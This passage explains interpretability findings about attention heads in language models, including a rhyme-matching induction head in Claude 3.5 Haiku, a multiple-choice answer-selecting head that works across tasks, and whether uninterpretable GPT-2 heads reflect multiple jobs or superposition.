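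A head can also seem to do many jobs when it does one general job. In a poem, an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues found that the QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of the token, while the OV circuit copies as usual.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is a harder case. It also works on sentiment classification and dialogue, using different features for each task. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. Several kinds of feature mark content as relevant, and W_K maps them close together even though they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The OV circuit copies the relevant content each time. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

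He et al. cite a study that tried to interpret the heads in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90% of them, so heads with a clear role seem to be a minority. But that figure doesn't show how many of the failures are due to heads doing several jobs or to superposition. A head with a single job could be just as hard to describe if the job uses many QK and OV directions, and splitting that head into rank-1 pieces would break one mechanism into many.
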